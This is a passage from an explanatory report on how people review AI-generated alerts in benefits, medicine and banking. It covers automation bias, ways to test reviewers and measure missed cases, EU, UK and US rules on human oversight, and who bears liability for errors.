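The design of the screen can make reviewers more likely to accept a tool's recommendations. Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend action against people who may have no right to stay. According to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained under freedom of information law and published in 2024, officials had to write an explanation when they rejected a recommendation but not when they accepted one. The Home Office says that the tool follows fixed rules instead of learning from data, and that an official reviews every recommendation.

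Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one minute and rejecting it takes ten. An official who has an hour to decide 20 cases can reject at most four. If seven of the recommendations are wrong, the official will accept at least three of them, however good their judgement is. Over a year, the office would see a low rejection rate and might conclude that the tool was accurate.

Asking officials to give a short reason whenever they accept or reject a recommendation would be better than dropping explanations, which can show what officials knew that the tool didn't. If that takes too long, the office could ask for reasons for every rejection and a random tenth of acceptances, and give officials extra time for both. It could also ask for the reason before showing the recommendation, so that officials can't repeat the tool's wording.

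It can be reasonable to make one response to an alert take more effort than the other. MASAI's instruction to call back the riskiest 1% deliberately made it harder to disagree with the AI, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test. An organisation that does this should first decide which error it wants fewer of. The drug warnings that doctors routinely dismiss make disagreeing easier than agreeing, probably unintentionally.

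### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers can catch a system's mistakes only if they can do the work without it. A 2025 study of colonoscopy suggests this ability may fade. Doctors at four Polish centres had started using AI that highlights possible polyps during the examination. Researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

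The doctors were experienced, which makes the fall more worrying, but the study didn't assign anyone to use AI or go without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled over the period, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer adenomas. The patients may have differed too, and three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over many years. Sánchez calls the finding a signal that needs testing, which seems right.

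The same review describes a randomised trial in which AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Taking the AI away to protect doctors' skills could therefore do patients more harm than good. Having doctors do a share of cases without it is a precaution that gives up less of this benefit. Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's output may also help, although nobody seems to have tested whether it preserves skill. It does at least leave a record of each reviewer's first judgement, so a manager can check whether those judgements get worse from year to year.

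### Seeded cases

An organisation can test its own review process by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this routinely. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener spots it. The screener then learns that the threat was fake.

Planted cases used to test the review of AI alerts must include both wrong and right AI output. A benefits office could take an old claim that a thorough investigation had cleared, change the names, and return it to the queue with a flag. It could also plant a proven fraud without a flag. The share of wrong flags that reviewers reject shows whether they are checking or just agreeing. The office has to withdraw each planted case before it leads to a letter or a payment, and it should tell reviewers that it runs such tests.

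Planted cases can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images of cluttered objects for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. A queue with many planted frauds could therefore make reviewers look more alert than they usually are.

Small samples can also mislead. A reviewer who rejects 16 of 20 planted wrong flags scores 80%, but their true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. An office should combine results across a team for some time before it compares individuals.

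The known answers also have to be right. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian school students judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis. AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60% to 65% when their answers were scored against the public database that supplied the X-rays. Three radiology readers then graded the X-rays afresh and considered 23 of them too uncertain to call. On the other 27, the gain was about two percentage points and could have been due to chance. Whether students seemed to rely on the AI too much also depended on how the researchers treated the uncertain cases. The readers often disagreed with one another, so their grades weren't fully reliable either.

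An office should plant cases that have solid proof. The results will measure how well reviewers handle clear cases, and reviewers will probably do worse on doubtful ones.

An organisation can test whether reviewers respond to the evidence or to its source by hiding the source. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists checked a first reader's marks on mammograms from 220 women. For half of the women, the radiologists didn't know whether a colleague or an AI had made the marks.

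### Random checks of unflagged cases

Planted cases test the reviewers, but finding out what the system misses requires checking a random sample of unflagged cases. The sample has to be large because missed cases are rare among them. In the first benefits office, the system flagged 80 frauds and missed another 20, which were among the 9,425 claims it didn't flag. A random check of 500 unflagged claims would find about one of those frauds on average, with about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

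An office that finds no fraud in 500 randomly chosen unflagged claims can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.6% of the unflagged claims are fraudulent. If a share p of them is fraudulent, the chance of finding no fraud in the sample is (1 − p) to the power of 500, which falls to 5% when p is 0.6%, or about 3 ÷ 500. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. But there could still be as many as 57 frauds among the 9,425 unflagged claims, in which case the system's sensitivity would be 58% instead of 80%.

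Directing more of the checks to claims just below the threshold finds more frauds for the same effort, as U.S. Bank's investigators discovered. Each checked claim then has to be weighted by the number of claims it represents, as in the biopsy example. Reviewers should still check some of the lowest-scoring claims, because a kind of fraud the model wasn't trained on could receive any score.

### What an override rate means

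Many organisations monitor how often reviewers override the system because they already have that number. As with the allergy and kidney alerts, a decision-maker can learn little from it alone. In the invented example below, reviewers override 5% of 2,000 flags in each of three offices.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 100 | 100 | 1,720 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 | 100 |
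| Overrides that were right | 90 | 5 | 100 |
| Wrong flags that reviewers accepted | 10 | 95 | 1,620 |
| Share of accepted flags that were right | 99.5% | 95% | 15% |

Office A has a good system and excellent reviewers, who catch nine wrong flags in ten. Office B has the same system, but its reviewers choose which flags to override no better than chance. They dismiss 95 real frauds and leave the share of correct flags unchanged. In office C, every override is correct, but the review is still close to useless because 94% of the wrong flags get through. The three offices would look the same if judged against a target override rate, whether 5% or any other figure.

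Telling them apart requires outcomes for both overrides and acceptances. If an office follows up only the flags its reviewers accepted, it never learns which overrides were mistakes. It could instead pick 100 overrides and 100 acceptances at random and have an experienced investigator check them without knowing what the system or the first reviewer concluded. The investigator would find that about 95 of the 100 overrides in office B were real frauds, and that about 85 of the 100 acceptances in office C were genuine claims.

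A single override that turns out badly doesn't show that the reviewer was careless. A reviewer who closes ten flagged claims, each with a 10% chance of being fraudulent, will let one fraud through on average, and may have been right to close all ten. Managers who punish reviewers for that one fraud will teach them to accept every flag.

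## What must reviewers be told by law, and who is liable when they err?

Most of the law on AI alerts applies to the companies that build the systems and the organisations that use them. It generally requires them to choose competent reviewers and give those reviewers information, but rarely specifies which figures to include. None of the rules below clearly entitles a reviewer to know what share of the system's flags are right.

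### The European Union's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, systems that score people's creditworthiness, and AI in many medical devices. The Act sets different duties for the system's developer (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer").

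The provider must supply instructions for use. *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires these to state the system's level of accuracy, "including its metrics", and any known circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", they must also describe how the system performs for specific groups of people.

A provider could comply without giving the figure a reviewer most needs. In the first benefits office, the provider could truthfully say that the system was 95% accurate without mentioning that only one flag in seven was right. The provider may not know that proportion, because it depends on how common fraud is at the office. The office could work it out, but Article 13 doesn't require it to. The instructions also go to the organisation, which may never pass them on to the reviewer.

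The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to deliver the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it in any particular case. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. But these requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't mention error rates.

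It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to use reviewers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could arguably include enough time for each case, but the article has no explicit time requirement and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and a doctor working at that speed could still be competent, trained and authorised to reject the software's finding.

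In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, even though reviewers can also distrust good advice. They object more strongly to the Act's requirement that the provider make reviewers aware of the bias, because the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where the provider has little control over how people work.

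Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. A regulator would have to show that a reviewer had deferred to the system, and for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer. Unlike an experimenter, a regulator investigating a single refused claim can't rerun it without the AI. They suggest that the technical standards for complying with the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

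The duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through its Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because those standards were late. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. By October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared.

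Many older systems will have more time to comply or be exempt. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system already in use before a cut-off date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty already in force. Organisations had to ensure that staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not, had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, so offering a course may be enough, even if it doesn't help staff spot wrong flags.

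### Is a flag only preparation?

The vendor of an alert system can argue that the high-risk rules do not apply because the system only prepares a decision that a person makes. Article 6(3) contains an exemption of this kind. It covers systems that are on the Act's list of high-risk uses but pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The system must also meet one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or a preparatory one.

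That argument will usually fail for systems that score people. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* notes that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles individuals. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's economic situation, reliability or behaviour. A model that scores benefit claimants for fraud does this, even if staff review its flags carefully. Software that translates claimants' letters or sorts them into folders could still qualify for the exemption.

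Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The law firm Freshfields adds that the degree of human involvement can still support a claim that the system's role is only preparatory. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, so the Court of Justice of the European Union may eventually have to decide how much involvement is enough. A provider that claims an exemption on that ground must still register the system and document its reasoning, which the authorities can ask to see.

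Under the draft guidelines, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations. A benefits office that set up a general chatbot to assess claims might therefore have to measure the chatbot's accuracy and write the instructions for using it. The chatbot's original developer may also have duties. DLA Piper (2026) warns that a company whose marketing mentions public-sector decisions may not avoid the high-risk label just by excluding those decisions in its terms of service.

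Many of the alerts in earlier sections would probably fall outside these rules. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, though DLA Piper considers it unclear how far that exception reaches. A card-fraud score that a bank later used to refuse someone a loan would be a difficult case. Simple data matching like HMRC's may not count as AI at all, since under the draft guidelines the Act doesn't cover every automated decision-making system.

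### When the score is the decision

Data protection law already covers automated processing of personal data, whether or not AI is involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people generally have safeguards, such as the right to ask for a human to intervene and to contest the decision.

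In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision. The case concerned the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

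The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated. Article 22 also requires a significant effect on the applicant. The Court considered this condition met because the German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was poor.

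The judges wanted to close a gap in the applicant's protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have owed an explanation, and the lender couldn't have given one because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Many reviewers of AI alerts also don't know how the scores they see were calculated.

The Court didn't say how much reliance counts as "strongly", and a high rate of agreement with the score can't by itself settle whether reviewers rely on it that much. An organisation that had tested its reviewers with planted cases would have much better evidence that they don't just follow the score.

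In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula didn't count as one. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Data protection law gives this right to the person who was scored, but not to the employee who has to act on the score.

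### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. They allow most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

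Under the new Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, has been updating its guidance for the new law. In its earlier guidance on AI, it already expected reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, to weigh it up instead of applying it routinely, and to consider other relevant factors.

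Whether a reviewer is meaningfully involved should depend as much on how much evidence they see as on their authority. There is a fairly strong case that DWP's caseworkers are meaningfully involved, because they never see the model's score and have to examine the claimant's documents. The case is much weaker for the HMRC staff who suspended child benefit on little more than a match, although they too had the authority to decide.

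### American rules for clinicians and banks

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so a reviewer's legal position depends on the industry. In medicine, Congress made the clinician's ability to check a recommendation part of the test for whether software counts as a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a health professional's decision can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. It can't analyse medical images, so software that analyses mammograms doesn't qualify. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations to diagnose or treat a patient.

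The FDA's guidance suggests that developers can meet this condition by having the software or its labelling describe the intended patients, the data it needs, the logic of the algorithm and the results of its validation. It should also point out missing or unusual data about the patient. A sepsis alarm is unlikely to qualify, because a clinician in an emergency has no time to review all this information. The agency's 2022 guidance gave alarms for sepsis and stroke as examples of devices.

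In January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance with a more permissive version. The earlier version generally treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A single recommendation is easier to use, but the clinician no longer sees alternatives that might have led them to reconsider.

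The statutory test assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so, and will judge the recommendation better as a result. Experiments with explanations have had mixed results, so they support that assumption only weakly. The test also concerns what the developer intends, so it can't ensure that anyone in a busy clinic opens the explanation.

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, comes closer to requiring the information a reviewer needs. Since January 2025, developers of certified health records software have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive model they supply. These include unsuitable uses of the model, the data used to develop it, and its test results, with results on outside data if they exist. A doctor could in principle look up the weaknesses of a sepsis model that came with the hospital's records system. But in December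 2025 the government proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on developers, so a hospital that relies on them needs to check whether it will still get the information.

Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not an AI tool, make any decision to refuse cover because a treatment isn't medically necessary. That requirement alone wouldn't have changed much at Cigna, where a doctor already signed every denial. The law also requires the professional to consider the patient's clinical history and circumstances, which is more useful because a doctor can't do that without opening the file.

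For banks, the main source has been guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. The 2011 version, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, independent people who can find a model's limits and have the influence to get it changed. It also said banks should compare a model's output with actual outcomes. A bank's validation staff do this work, and the analyst who reviews the alerts may never see the results.

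Federal regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026 with a version that gives banks more discretion and is aimed mainly at large ones. The new version leaves out generative AI, so it doesn't cover how to test a language model that writes assessments of money-laundering alerts. A bank's other duties still apply to such a model.

### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green, who ran the loan and bail experiments with Yiling Chen, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made by machines alone, some stressed that officials could override the algorithm, and some required human input to be "meaningful".

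He argues first that the experimental evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them, because they judge an algorithm's quality badly and often override it in the wrong cases. He then argues that a policy that relies on them anyway gives governments a reason to adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too unreliable, and lets the vendor and the agency blame any error on the official who was supposed to catch it.

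Green would put the burden on the agency instead. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Under this approach, the Dutch tax authority would have had to show, before sending any letters, that its staff could tell an honest mistake from fraud.

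Johannes Walter of the ZEW economic research institute shares this concern. He complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight "as a panacea". The EDPS reaches a similar conclusion and gives the example of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

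The EDPS recommends a presumption of automation, under which an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system would have to plan as if nobody would catch its errors. The organisation could no longer justify a high error rate by pointing to the reviewer, and it would need safeguards in the system itself, such as handing unclear cases to a person. The EDPS stresses that telling operators about a system's limits isn't enough. All of this is advice about good practice, not an interpretation of the law, so an organisation that ignores it doesn't necessarily break any rule.

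There is still a good case for keeping human review. Green's evidence comes largely from people who had the same data as the algorithm, or less. Reviewers with their own information, like the Allegheny hotline staff, are more likely to notice a wrong score. Removing the reviewer also wouldn't improve a bad algorithm, and people could be accused of fraud without an official checking the case first, as happened in Michigan.

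Reviewers may also have value beyond catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles for a person in an automated process, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the people affected with dignity, or slowing the process down. A claimant who can explain a missed letter to an official gets something that a lower error rate wouldn't provide. But an official can't do any of this well in a few seconds, so a law that requires human review should probably specify the reviewer's role and how much time it takes.

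Green's proposal is compatible with keeping reviewers, since he objects to relying on untested oversight. But good tests are expensive. A small council that buys a fraud-detection tool can't run a trial like MASAI, and if the law required one, the council might go back to checking claims on a hunch.

### Who pays for a mistake?

In most cases in this report, the reviewer wouldn't personally pay. If an employee wrongly refuses a claim, the person affected would usually complain about or sue the organisation. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation from the organisation responsible for unlawful processing, and the AI Act provides for fines on providers and deployers. Neither is aimed at the individual employee, though the employer can still discipline or dismiss them.

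Developers are becoming easier to sue in Europe for some kinds of harm. A new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective diagnostic system won't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive covers physical and psychological injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a parent whose benefit an agency had stopped. The European Commission proposed another directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

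Doctors face more legal risk than most reviewers because patients can often sue them personally. American courts ask whether the doctor met the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent colleague would have done. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who gives standard treatment is fairly safe from liability even if the AI correctly recommended something else, but one who follows unusual AI advice and harms a patient risks being held liable.

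Ordinary people may see it differently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not similarly protect the doctor.

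### A missed flag in front of a jury

The most direct evidence on reviewers comes from an experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants read different versions of what an AI system had found on the same scan. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

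| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and its error rate | 34% | 56% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |
| The AI flagged it, and its error rate | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist missed the same abnormality in each case, but looked considerably worse when the AI had flagged it, which added to the radiologist's legal risk. When the AI had missed it too, the radiologist was not clearly protected, because the small differences from the first row could be due to chance.

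Disclosing the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. Participants who read that the AI had flagged the scan also learned what share of its flags were wrong (100% minus its precision). In the brain-bleed case, this reduced support for the patient by 24 percentage points, to below the level without AI. Participants who read that the AI had missed the abnormality learned what share of unflagged scans have one. A low share suggests that the scan was hard to read, and disclosing it reduced support for the patient by 16 points. The effects in the cancer case were in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance.

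Participants read a short description on their own, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating as real jurors would. The experiment also doesn't show that disclosure makes verdicts fairer. Even if an AI's flags are usually wrong, a particular flag may have marked something that any careful radiologist should have seen.

The cost rule shows roughly how much this could affect a radiologist's work. Suppose that without AI, missing a brain bleed is as bad for the radiologist as 20 false alarms. The radiologist should order more tests if the chance of a bleed is above 4.8%. If the harm to the radiologist from a miss rises in proportion to the share of jurors who side with the patient, an AI flag makes a miss as bad as about 26 false alarms and lowers the threshold to 3.7%. The radiologist then has a reason to test flagged patients whose chance of a bleed is between 3.7% and 4.8%, even though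 those tests are no more useful to the patients than before. If jurors learned how often the flags were wrong, the threshold would rise to 5.4%.

The shift could be much larger if managers or insurers treated every ignored flag as evidence of carelessness. A wrongly dismissed flag leaves a record that is easy to find after something goes wrong, whereas an unnecessary scan rarely leads to a lawsuit. Liability is even more lopsided for banks that report defensively, because American law protects them from customer lawsuits over suspicious activity reports but lets regulators penalise them for failing to file.

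Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In her 2019 article of that name, she describes accidents that were blamed on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. A reviewer who didn't choose the threshold, never learned the precision and had four minutes for each flag fits that description.

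The mock-juror results suggest that having the system's error rates available as evidence is one practical protection. These rates would need to come from the hospital's own patients, at the threshold in use when the radiologist read the scan. A hospital that has never followed up its flags can't give those rates to its radiologists before a decision or to a jury afterwards.
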